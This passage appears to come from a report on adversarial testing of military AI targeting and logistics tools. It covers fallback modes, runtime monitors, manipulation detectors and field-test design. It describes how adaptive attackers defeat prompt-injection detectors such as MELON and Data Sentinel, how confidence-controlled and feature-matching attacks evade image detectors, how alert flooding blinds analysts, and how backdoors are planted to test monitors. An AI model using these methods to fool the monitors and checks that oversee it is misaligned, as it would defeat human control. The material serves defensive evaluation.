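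*Resilience* includes recovery as well as graceful degradation. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a resilient system as one that withstands attacks, continues its essential work in a degraded state, and regains its full capability in time for the mission. A security evaluation curve has no time axis, so it can't measure how quickly a system recovers. A tool that still gets 70 cases in 100 right during an attack but needs five weeks to recover might degrade gracefully yet be of little use in a six-week campaign.

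A *fail-safe* system responds to a failure by entering a harmless state, like a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. A *fail-operational* system continues its essential function, like an airliner that can keep flying after losing an engine. A fail-safe system can go from full performance to none in a single step, so it may satisfy the limit on harm but not the requirement for a gradual decline. Whether stopping is harmless depends on the system's task.

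### Abstention

The simplest way for a classifier to abstain is to decline to answer when its highest score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes errors but also correct answers. Suppose a classifier that answers all 100 cases gets 20 wrong. With a threshold of 0.7 it might answer 80 and get 8 wrong, and with a threshold of 0.9 it might answer 50 and get 2 wrong. The error rate among its answers falls from 20 percent to 10 and then 4, but analysts have to handle 20 and then 50 cases themselves.

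Testers have to report both the share of cases a tool answers and the share of those answers that are wrong, because a tool that never answers makes no errors. In the earlier example, A at full strength answers 75 percent of cases and gets 6.7 percent of those wrong.

Attackers can also try to defeat the confidence threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues assume an attacker who tries to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because a slightly stricter threshold would stop an attacker who barely passed it. A system facing such an attacker cannot rely on low confidence scores to decide when to abstain. Evidence from outside the classifier is a better reason to abstain, such as radar detecting nothing where the camera shows a tank.

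To provoke abstention, testers run attacks at each strength, including some designed to produce high scores, and mix in clean pictures that are hard for ordinary reasons such as poor light. They record the share of cases answered and the error rate among the answers. They also count abstentions on clean, easy cases, because users who see many of these will probably try to turn the feature off.

Abstention in a targeting tool can help the enemy hide something. If the tool has low confidence in its classification of a vehicle and leaves it off the list without notice, the enemy has hidden the vehicle without causing a wrong label. The vehicle should stay on the list, marked as unassessed, and testers should count a missing entry as a missed detection.

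### Fallback modes

Abstention applies to single cases, while a fallback mode changes how the whole system operates, often after a manipulation alert. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, recommends that developers specify fallback behaviour in advance and make it bounded and cautious. The system has to monitor its own state continuously, including its computing power, energy, bandwidth and confidence, to detect when it should switch to a fallback mode.

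**Runtime assurance** pairs the AI with a monitor and a simpler controller. Engineers set limits on the AI's outputs, and the monitor, which is separate from the AI, checks each output against them. If an output breaks a limit, the monitor blocks it and hands control to the simpler controller, whose behaviour the engineers have already verified. The AI gets control back once conditions have been normal for a set time. In the targeting tool, the monitor might block any strike option whose blast radius reaches a listed hospital. The simpler controller might be a program that only sorts confirmed sightings by date. It is less useful than the AI when the AI is working well, but no one can manipulate it with a planted post.

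A monitor can check only what it can measure. It can compare a blast radius with a map of hospitals, but it can't determine whether a launcher in an image is real. Runtime assurance therefore works better for an aircraft, which has measurable limits on speed and altitude, than for a tool whose worst mistake is naming the wrong target.

Testers can test the switch itself without a clever attack by replacing the AI with a program that produces bad outputs on command. They count how many of those outputs get past the monitor and time the handover. They also measure how well the simpler controller does the job and how often the monitor intervenes in clean runs. They should then attack the complete system, because a decoy may fool both the AI and the monitor if the two rely on the same camera.

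Pentagon guidance covers these methods, but not yet for decision-support tools built around language models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance, adversarial testing and failure path testing, but excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a broader scope and presents an architecture for runtime assurance, but leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

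**Reversion to an earlier model version** is mainly a defence against a poisoned update. The operators stop further updates, load the last version that passed its tests, and run a set of known cases to confirm it still works. They then recheck the suspect version's recommendations, which may take the longest. Reversion won't help if the older version already had the backdoor, and it will probably do little against decoys or doctored pictures, since attacks often transfer between models. It can also be impossible for contractual reasons, for example if the only earlier language model comes from a supplier the government has since banned.

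In a test, engineers poison an update in an isolated copy of the system. They measure how long operators take to revert it, how much performance returns, and what share of the suspect recommendations the operators trace.

**Reduced authority** keeps the AI running but limits what it can do. The targeting tool might continue to list vehicles but stop ranking them, or it might lose access to the program that plans strikes. Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may not follow an order to do less. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also recommends making critical constraints enforceable by software while the system runs, although it infers the problems with agents from their properties, not from operational tests. Testers trigger the restricted mode and then try to make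 the agent do something forbidden through prompt injection. None of these attempts should succeed. Testers also measure how much useful work the tool can still do, because users will be tempted to lift a restriction that makes the tool useless.

**Handover to a human** works only if a person has the time and information to take over. The system has to announce the handover, show its current information and list which of its sources or functions it has marked as unreliable. Some failures leave no time for this. Schaff (2026) observes in *Resilient and Adaptive Autonomy Using Multi-Agent Reasoning* that mitigation or shutdown often has to follow detection at machine speed. In such cases, the system should take a cautious step by itself and hand over afterwards.

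Handovers can also fail when people receive too many cases to review. Suppose a tool produces 340 recommendations a day, the average rate at which US forces hit targets in the Iran campaign, and abstains in a quarter of cases, as A does at full strength. Analysts then receive 85 extra cases a day. At half an hour each, that is 42.5 hours of work, or a full shift for five people. Testing one handover at a time would miss this backlog, so a test should trigger many at once and count the cases that nobody reaches in time.

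### The FAIREST framework

The most direct attempt to turn these ideas into a military test method is FAIREST, which researchers at Virginia Tech developed for the Pentagon office that published the two guidebooks. It builds on FOREST, an earlier framework for cyberattacks. *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience*, from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), explains that FOREST divides the response to an attack into parts that testers can examine separately, including sensing the attack, informing the operators, deciding what to do and retesting afterwards. In slides on FOREST, SERC (2021) adds measures for some of the parts, such as the timing and accuracy of sensing. Examining the parts separately is useful because a system can fail at any of them. For example, it might detect an attack within a second and then cut off the wrong data feed.

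SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a summary published in March, lists eight testable requirements for systems with AI but doesn't define them. For the targeting tool, they might mean roughly the following.

| Requirement | A question for the targeting tool |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Does anyone or anything notice that the rankings have got worse? |
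| Root cause attribution | Was the cause fog, a broken sensor or an enemy? |
| Response | Does the system choose a suitable fallback? |
| Evaluation | Did the fallback improve matters? |
| Operator confidence | Do the analysts trust the tool as much as it currently deserves? |
| Operator readiness | Can they do their part of the response? |
| Execution assurance | Did the chosen response actually take place? |
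| Retesting | Does the system work properly afterwards? |

A security evaluation curve doesn't show several of these requirements. A system that recovers by luck could have the same curve as one that recovers because it identified a bad sensor, but only the second is likely to recover next time.

The project's final report, SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), organizes the method into nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The researchers demonstrated it in a simulation in which several agents cross a minefield as visibility worsens. Cornejo, Salado and colleagues, who entered a SERC competition on a similar problem, describe a version in which a drone surveys the ground, the drone and a human expert each predict where the mines are, a rover clears mines and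 soldiers follow the route they are given. Here, poor visibility could cause the drone to miss mines, and someone would have to decide how much to rely on the expert instead.

According to the March summary, the strategy based on FAIREST encountered fewer mines than the degraded model. The summary doesn't give the numbers, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The comparison is also a fairly easy test, because almost any sensible response should do better than continuing to use an impaired model.

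More importantly for adversarial testing, reduced visibility is different from manipulation. An enemy might wait until the system relies on the human expert and then feed the expert false reports. FAIREST offers a good list of things to test, but it leaves the modelling of cyberattacks and the choice of pass thresholds to future work, so it doesn't yet establish how a system copes with a deliberate attack or how much harm is acceptable.

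### When the enemy wants the system to stop

Most fallbacks make a system do less, which is not always safe. In missile defence, an enemy may want the system to do less. For example, software might sort radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and debris, and recommend which ones to intercept. An enemy who can't get a missile classified as debris may still be able to lower the software's confidence enough to trigger a fallback.

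Suppose 100 tracks are all real missiles, and the software performs like A at full strength, with 70 right answers, 25 abstentions and 5 wrong answers. The number of missiles that get through unopposed then depends on what the crew does when the software abstains. If the crew holds fire, 30 get through, but if it fires, only 5 do.

Firing at every uncertain track is not a solution either. If the 100 tracks were airliners and the software abstained equally often, the defender would fire interceptors at 25 of them. The enemy could also use up the defender's interceptors with cheap decoys that are just convincing enough to cause doubt.

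This task calls for a fail-operational design, in which the fallback continues to defend against the clearest threats using evidence that is difficult to fake. Using a simple rule based on speed and trajectory, the system could keep intercepting ballistic missiles without the AI, since no airliner moves like one. The rule would be much less effective against slow drones and cruise missiles, so the defence would degrade without stopping entirely.

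Biggio, Corona and colleagues call an attack that disrupts normal operation an availability violation, such as causing so many false alarms that the system becomes useless. In 2014 they wrote that availability attacks on a classifier during use were possible in some applications but not of interest at the time. Fallback modes make such attacks more attractive because the enemy only has to trigger the system's safeguards rather than break the system. A more sensitive trigger catches more real attacks but also makes this tactic easier.

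A test should therefore include a red team whose only goal is to put the system into fallback and keep it there. Testers can score how long it stays there, what resources the attacker uses per minute and how many missiles get through during that time. They should also check how the system leaves fallback. The white paper on defence research calls for control to return to the operator "the moment connectivity or confidence returns", but an enemy who can jam a link on and off could then make the system switch in and out of fallback repeatedly. Requiring a short period of stability first would make this harder, but would also keep the system in fallback longer.

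Graceful degradation is usually easier for the targeting tool, since delaying a list by an hour may do little harm. But if a launcher is about to fire, an hour's delay could do as much harm as a mistake. One tool may therefore need different fallbacks for different tasks.

### Failures that an average hides

Whether A's five errors at full strength are tolerable depends on which cases it got wrong, and the total doesn't show that. If the 100 cases contained exactly five launchers, A might have missed all of them, and its curve would look the same as if it had mislabelled five lorries. Hiding a missile unit is what Biggio and Roli call a targeted attack, which aims at particular cases, as opposed to an indiscriminate attack, which aims to cause errors in any cases. They also distinguish attackers who want one specific wrong label from those who will accept any.

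This is why the definition sets a separate limit $L_k$ for each kind of error. Each error rate also needs the right denominator. Five missed launchers are 5 percent of all cases but 100 percent of launchers, and a limit on missed launchers should use the percentage of launchers.

Separate limits make a test more expensive. With eight kinds of error and four attack strengths, testers have 32 rates to estimate, and each one needs enough trials for a reliable estimate. The limits also conflict. Lowering the score needed to label a vehicle a launcher reduces the number of missed launchers but puts more lorries on the target list, and some systems won't meet both limits at any threshold. Separate limits are still better, because a combined score would hide this problem.

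Even a detection rate for launchers is an average over launchers. A tool might find 99 percent of them and miss the one the enemy cares about, which stands under a particular bridge at a particular angle to the sun. Testers can let the red team choose the cases, then record the weakest attack that succeeds against each one. Risse and colleagues drew their robustness curves from this sort of information, so a tester with such a curve can also list the cases that failed first and look for what they have in common.

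Mathematical guarantees don't remove the difficulty. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the probability of error under attacks of various strengths and types without collecting extra test data. The method covers support vector regression and related techniques, which are much simpler than the models in a tool like Maven. It also assumes that the underlying cases are drawn at random from the same source as the training data, and that the attacker then alters each one within a defined range. An enemy who can choose where to park the launcher doesn't have to meet that assumption.

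## What a manipulation alert has to do

A manipulation alert meant to trigger a fallback mode hardly helps users if it comes too late or goes off fifty times a day for no reason.

### Five measures of a useful alert

Testers can score an alert on five measures. The *catch rate* is the share of attacks that set it off, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean inputs that do. *Delay* is the time from when a manipulated input arrives to when the alert appears. The other two are whether the alert identifies the suspect source and whether it includes instructions for the user.

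Suppose forty new accounts post the false report about the warehouse by the river. A banner that reads "possible manipulation" would count as a detection, but the analyst would have to search thousands of inputs to find the cause. A better alert would list the forty posts, show that no image supports them, mark the one target that depends on them, and recommend delaying any strike on it until a radar aircraft has passed over. Even this alert would be useless after the strike, so testers should compare how long it takes to appear with the time available for the decision.

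Testers can score the source an alert names by comparing it with the red team's record of what it planted. The alert's advice is harder to score, but one way is to follow it exactly and see whether the harm goes away.

Testers also have to decide whether to count inputs or attacks. If a detector has a 10 percent chance of catching each of the forty posts, and the catches are independent, it will flag at least one about 98.5 percent of the time ($1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.985$). But if the posts are near copies, a detector that misses one will probably miss them all, and the chance of flagging any could be close to 10 percent.

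### Why low confidence is not an alert

A low confidence score means that the classifier rated no label as much more likely than the others. The cause is usually fog, distance or an odd angle, so raising a manipulation alert for every low score would produce many false alarms.

It would also miss the high-confidence attacks that defeat a confidence threshold. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, explain how attackers control the confidence. A classifier gives each label $i$ a raw score $Z_i$ before converting the scores to probabilities. An attack that aims for a wrong label $t$ can look for a small change to the picture that achieves

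$$Z_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i \ge \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the lead the attacker wants over the next label. With $\kappa = 0$, the wrong label only just wins, and a confidence threshold might lead the classifier to abstain. With a larger $\kappa$, the classifier reports the wrong label with high confidence, usually at the price of a slightly larger change to the picture.

### How detectors work and what defeats them

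**Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** measure how far a new input lies from the training data. At a 2022 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described a "confidence assessment" that calculates this distance. Such a detector might flag a painted pattern unlike anything in the training pictures, but it might also flag the first snow of the year or a new model of lorry. The National Academies committee on Air Force testing writes that AI models cannot robustly detect data from outside their training distribution.

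An inflatable tank easily defeats this kind of detector because it looks like the tanks in the training data. A more technical attack makes a doctored picture resemble an ordinary one inside the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes altering a picture until its internal representation at one layer of the network matches that of a normal picture of something else, and reports that this was effective against many detectors.

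**Cross-checks** compare sensors or models and raise an alert when they disagree, for example when the camera shows a tank but radar finds no metal because the tank is inflatable. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that work by different mechanisms, since an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. This is sound if the signals are independent. Two detectors that each miss 10 percent of attacks will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but up to 10 percent if they fail on the same cases. Image models trained on similar pictures often fail on the same cases. An enemy can also add metal reflectors to the inflatable tank so that it fools the radar too. Sensors also disagree when there is no attack, for example when the radar image is ten minutes older than the photograph.

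A cross-check can also compare two runs of one model. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent once on the user's request and once on a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past MELON in 76 percent of cases on one model without using any knowledge of how it worked. With full knowledge, they reached 95 percent by writing text that had a different effect in the second run.

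**Provenance checks** examine where an input came from and whether anyone has altered it since. If a drone attaches a digital signature to each image, software can detect a change to a single pixel. The signature doesn't show whether the scene was real, so a photograph of a decoy passes the check. Public posts usually have no signature. An enemy who captures a radio or steals a signing key can also send false data with a valid signature. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that testers include attackers who forge provenance labels wherever outsiders can influence those labels.

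**Performance monitors** check whether the system is getting worse. In the targeting tool, a monitor might insert 50 stored images with known answers into each hour's work. If accuracy fell from 95 to 70 percent, errors on these images would rise from about 3 an hour to 15, and the monitor would raise an alert. A backdoor that hides launchers near one bridge would cause no extra errors on the stored images unless one of them showed that bridge. The monitor could use live cases instead, but someone would first have to find the right answers, which may take days. An enemy can also lower performance so slowly that the decline looks seasonal.

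**A language model's own report** is the easiest alert to build, since developers only have to ask the model to point out suspicious text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BrowseSafe++* on web pages, most of which contained prompt injections the researchers had found on real websites. They asked each model whether a page contained an attack, and separately gave it a normal task on the same page. When a model followed the planted instruction, it had recognised the attack in the separate check 74 percent of the time. Being able to detect an attack often didn't protect the model during the task, which is an argument for running the check as a separate step before the main model reads the text.

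A separate check can also be vulnerable to manipulation because it uses a language model to read the hostile text. Data Sentinel gives its detector model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this check in every trial with text that redefined the user's task without interfering with the secret word.

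### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the targeting tool receives 10,000 inputs a day and an enemy has manipulated 10 of them. A detector catches 90 percent of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 manipulated inputs and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Of the day's roughly 109 alerts, 9 are real, so an analyst who opens one has about an 8 percent chance of finding an attack.

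In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are manipulated, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. In this example, a perfect catch rate would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8 percent to 9 percent. To make half of the alerts real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.09 percent.

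Now suppose the enemy learns how the detector works and cuts its catch rate to 10 percent. The detector catches 1 manipulated input and misses 9, and about 1 percent of alerts are real. The daily total falls only from 109 to 101, well within the variation analysts would expect, so they could not tell from the number of alerts that the detector had almost stopped working.

Chen and colleagues' results show how current detectors would handle this mix of inputs. They report accuracy and false alarm rates for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. Half of their test pages contained attacks, so the catch rates below can be calculated from those two figures. The last two columns apply the catch and false alarm rates to 10,000 inputs, 10 of which are attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that the researchers trained, and the other three are general-purpose models that they asked to look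 for attacks.

| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | 145 | 1 in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% | 411 | 1 in 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | 1,440 | 1 in 149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% | 2,107 | 1 in 216 |

These figures probably understate how well the general-purpose models perform. The clean pages may have been harder than average, because most were copies of pages that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious, with the attack removed. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection, and its false alarm rate rose to 7.4 percent when it read the pages in a simpler text format. None of the pages were intercepts or intelligence reports. Even so, a general-purpose model with a short instruction to look for attacks seems a poor source of alerts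 for people with little time.

Refusals complicate the scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify between 25 and 30 percent of the pages. Its false alarm rate on HTML pages was 6.5 percent when refusals were excluded and 23.6 percent when every refusal counted as an alert. Testers should decide how to count refusals before the test, and the rule should match what the fielded tool does when its detector gives no answer.

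Two changes that take fairly little effort can improve the odds that an alert is real. The tool can run a second check on flagged inputs only. If that check keeps 90 percent of the real alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, about 8 real alerts and 1 false one remain, though only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. The tool can also restrict its alerts to inputs that affect the targets under consideration. If 500 of the 10,000 inputs do so, including all 10 manipulated ones, the original detector produces about 14 alerts, of which 9 are real. This restriction does little against hiding, because a launcher that the enemy has kept off the list has no entry for an alert to attach to.

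### Testing the monitor

Testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, a task the National Academies committee calls intractable. The committee proposes testing the monitor instead. Testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the AI model fail, then check whether the monitor detects the deviation.

For the targeting tool, engineers might plant a backdoor in an isolated copy, such as one that makes the image model overlook launchers whenever a certain road sign is in view. They run the copy on clean images for a day to count false alarms. Then they introduce the sign and record whether the monitor raises an alert, how long it takes, and whether it attributes the fault to the image model or, wrongly, to the camera. They should repeat the test with weaker backdoors, from one that hides half of all launchers to one that hides a single launcher, to find the smallest failure the monitor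 can detect. The people who built the monitor shouldn't know the trigger in advance.

Testers using this method don't need to discover the enemy's actual trigger, because a monitor that responds to falling accuracy should respond whatever the cause. But the committee recommends such monitors for attacks that degrade overall performance, and an enemy hiding one missile unit has no reason to do that. A monitor that passes the test at 50 percent and fails it at a single launcher protects against sabotage of the whole tool but very little against concealment.

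Simulated failures are also limited to those that testers can imagine. In the committee's view, defences trained on known attacks are not effective against novel ones, and a monitor that developers have tuned to a few simulated backdoors could similarly miss unfamiliar ones.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of doctored images, from seven papers, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first didn't know a detector existed, the second knew its type but not its settings, and the third knew everything about it.

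One of the detectors was a classifier with an extra label for "attack". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of attacks by the unaware attacker. The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, and had to change the pictures only about 10 percent more than without the detector. On small colour photographs, for which its developers had claimed nothing, the detector flagged 40 percent of clean pictures when set to catch 70 percent of the unaware attacker's attacks. The other nine also failed against an attacker who targeted them, although two made attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

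After this, researchers began to test their defences against adaptive attackers. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors, and circumvented all thirteen. Many developers had simply reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. A developer's statement that a detector "withstood adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless someone with a real interest in breaking the detector designed the attacks. Defences against doctored inputs have not improved much since, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that none yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

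Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models. They attacked twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90 percent against most of them. In their main test of detectors, the attacker tried to make an agent carry out a planted instruction in one of 80 scenarios. A language model wrote candidate texts and revised them based on the results, for up to 800 attempts. The table gives results for MELON and four detectors that screen text, all with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

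| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

If the test had used only the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard would have had perfect scores. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, largely because of false alarms. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks.

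These success rates overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded. Against PIGuard, the median successful attack took 46 attempts. On a live system, many of the 45 failed attempts would have raised alerts, and an analyst who saw dozens of alerts from one source would have had good reason to distrust the 46th message. The attacker also saw the detector's score after each attempt, which an enemy attacking a classified tool would not.

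An enemy can avoid both problems by practising on a copy of the detector, which is easy if anyone can obtain one. Keeping the detector out of enemy hands therefore helps, though Carlini and Wagner's attacks often worked after practice on a stand-in. Testers should report how many alerts the red team set off before its first success without an alert, both with and without a copy to practise on.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across a set of defences from 21.7 to 41.8 percent on one small model. Chen and colleagues found a much larger rise when they adapted injections from real websites against seven undefended agents. The unchanged injections worked on at most 4 percent of tasks. After up to 64 attempts,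 the success rate ranged from 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95 percent against Kimi K2.

How well a model resists manipulation also depends on which AI model the attacker uses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen agents share notes while they searched for text that would make a model take an unrelated action. They ran 100 scenarios against seven models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker and a limit of 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario. With Argon as the attacker, it resisted in 87 percent of scenarios, and in 66 percent when the limit rose to 320 attempts. The other six models resisted in 10 percent or fewer at the higher limit.

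Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outside defences for these trials, so the figures measure only the models, not any detector. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a version of their attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while an older attack broke it in 2. That suggests outside defences help, but it is hard to say how much because the scenarios were different and the limit on attempts was low. The trials do show that a test result can go out of date even if the defended system doesn't change, because the enemy can acquire a better model to attack with.

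Some defences do work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This code had an easier task than a manipulation alert because its developers knew exactly what to look for, as do the developers of a runtime monitor with a map of hospitals.

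### Flooding users with alarms

An enemy can defeat a detector by evading it or by triggering so many false alarms that users ignore it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes both kinds of failure in detectors for language models. Adaptive attacks push the catch rate towards zero, while harmless prompts that look malicious raise the false alarm rate.

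Suppose the enemy in the base-rate example publishes 1,000 posts that look like prompt injections but would do no harm, and the detector flags 800 of them. The day's alerts rise from 109 to 909, and only 9 of them, about 1 percent, are for harmful attacks. That is the same share as when the enemy cut the catch rate to 10 percent, but writing suspicious posts takes much less skill than evading a detector. The 800 alerts are not exactly mistakes, since an enemy did plant the posts, so testers should count them separately as alerts about hostile but harmless inputs.

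A flood of alerts can help the enemy. Analysts may start to dismiss alerts unread, or an administrator may raise the threshold until the flood stops, which also lets real attacks through. The enemy can also use alerts to discredit accurate reports. If a resident posts an accurate report of a launcher, the enemy can reply with an obvious prompt injection, hoping that the tool will flag the whole conversation and the analyst will discard it.

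The most useful response is to group similar posts. If 800 posts share wording, timing or accounts, the tool can present them as one alert with a count. A careful enemy will vary the posts, and may hide the real attack among them so that it ends up in the same group. The tool should therefore show separately any input that changes a recommendation. Harmless posts would stay in the background because they change nothing. Sorting by effect is harder to defeat than sorting by how suspicious the text looks, because an attack has to affect the output to be worth making.

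Users should be able to mute one source without muting all alerts of the same type. The tool can also treat a flood of alerts as a warning. A jump from 109 alerts to 909 is easy to detect, and a single message that someone is probably trying to provoke alarms would be more useful than the 800 extra alerts it would replace.

Automatically blocking flagged posts would save analysts from reviewing them, but it would let the enemy remove true reports by getting them flagged. It is safer to hold flagged posts aside with a note of what is missing, though someone still has to review them eventually.

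A test of flooding needs a red team that raises as many alerts as it can for several days and then carries out one real attack. Testers can record whether the alert for that attack appears near the top of the analysts' screen, how long it takes to get there, and what resources the flood required. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also counts how often a defence prompts users to approve an action, which flooding can increase too. Tests that last an afternoon will probably miss the effect of flooding on users, who need time to get tired of an alarm.

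## How an adversarial field test is run

An alert or fallback mode that works in the laboratory may fail in the field, so testers eventually have to attack the complete system outdoors. The Pentagon already has a standard process for cybersecurity tests, which Bastian (2025) divides into six phases in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation on the DARPA programme of that name. Testers establish the security requirements, map where an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses together with the developers. They then attack the system during development, probe the finished version with its owners' cooperation, and finally attack it as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian found only rudimentary versions of the first three phases and none of the last three.

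An AI field test can follow much the same order, but it also needs runs without an attack and a second round of attacks after repairs. One example is a test of a driverless vehicle that carries ammunition 6 kilometres along a cleared track to a forward unit while a crew supervises it from a distance. The vehicle averages 10 metres a second, so the trip takes ten minutes.

### Risks, enemy and access level

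The testers first ask the unit which failures would matter. The ammunition could arrive late or not at all, and the vehicle could leave the cleared track or hit someone. Before the test, the testers set a limit for each failure. They might, for instance, count a delay of more than ten minutes, or any departure from the track, as harm.

Next the testers write the threat model. This enemy wants to delay the ammunition. It knows the route, can reach the roadside at night and owns radio transmitters, but it can't enter the depot. To avoid overlooking a way in, the testers can trace the whole chain from the landscape to the finished model. Bastian marks eight points on it where an attacker could interfere, including the scene itself, the sensors, the link that carries their data, the training database and the model. In the SIGNAL Media interview *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*,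 he complains, much as Majumdar and colleagues do, that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. Changes to the roadside can also affect the training data, since engineers may retrain the software on footage from the vehicle's trips. The testers should list the points they judge to be out of the enemy's reach, because the result won't cover them.

They then choose an access level, preferably more than one, since the difference between white-box and hidden-box results shows how much protection secrecy gives. A single red team should start with hidden-box access and receive more information at each stage, because it can't forget what it has learned. But the team also improves with practice, so some of the apparent benefit of extra access will come from experience. Using a separate team for each access level avoids this problem, but the teams may differ in skill.

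### Finding attacks and measuring them

The search for attacks starts in simulation and on a similar vehicle, since field runs are too slow and expensive for the hundreds of attempts an attacker can make against a language model. The red team takes only its best candidates to the test range. There it has to keep the runs in which it chooses an attack apart from the runs that count. Suppose the vehicle fails one clean trip in ten and the red team tries twenty useless patterns once each. The chance that at least one of them seems to work is

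$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The team should therefore settle on an attack and then measure it on new runs.

These runs come in pairs. The vehicle drives the same route with the same load at about the same time of day, once with the attack and once without. Testers choose at random which run goes first, because light and mud change during the day, and they don't tell the crew. Twenty pairs might turn out like this:

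| | Arrives under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrives in the clean run** | 10 | 8 |
| **Fails in the clean run** | 1 | 1 |

The vehicle completed 18 clean runs and 11 attacked ones. Only the nine pairs with different results help to show whether the attack did anything, and in eight of them the attacked run was the one that failed. If the attack had no effect, each of the nine would be equally likely to go either way, and the attacked run would fail in at least eight of them about 2 percent of the time:

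$$\frac{9+1}{2^9} \approx 0.02.$$

Engineers can't remove poisoned training data between runs, so the testers need two copies of the software, one trained on clean data and the other on poisoned data.

For every run, the testers record whether any harm exceeded its limit, and whether and when the vehicle raised an alert. They calculate the alert's delay from the attack's start time in the red team's log, and the false alarm rate from the clean runs. They also need a rule for interventions. If a safety officer stops the vehicle just before it leaves the track, the run should still count as a failure, even though nothing bad happened.

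### Repair and retest

The developers then repair what they can. A repair that blocks only the exact attack they saw is of little use. RAND's radar model recovered almost completely after the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors, but the experiment didn't show how well it would perform against anything else. Repairs can also cause new faults, such as making the vehicle brake at shadows, so the clean runs have to be repeated too.

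For the retest, the red team repeats its old attacks to check that the repair works, and designs new ones based on its knowledge of the repair. As a precaution, testers can hide some of the successful first-round attacks from the developers and bring them back in the retest. If the vehicle resists only the attacks the developers saw, the repair was too narrow.

### What SABER sets out to do

DARPA started SABER to build a red team that can run tests of this kind on military AI. Before that, researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme's web page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown. SABER uses vehicles as targets to test the hypothesis that a red team with the latest methods can assess a system more effectively than a team without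 them.

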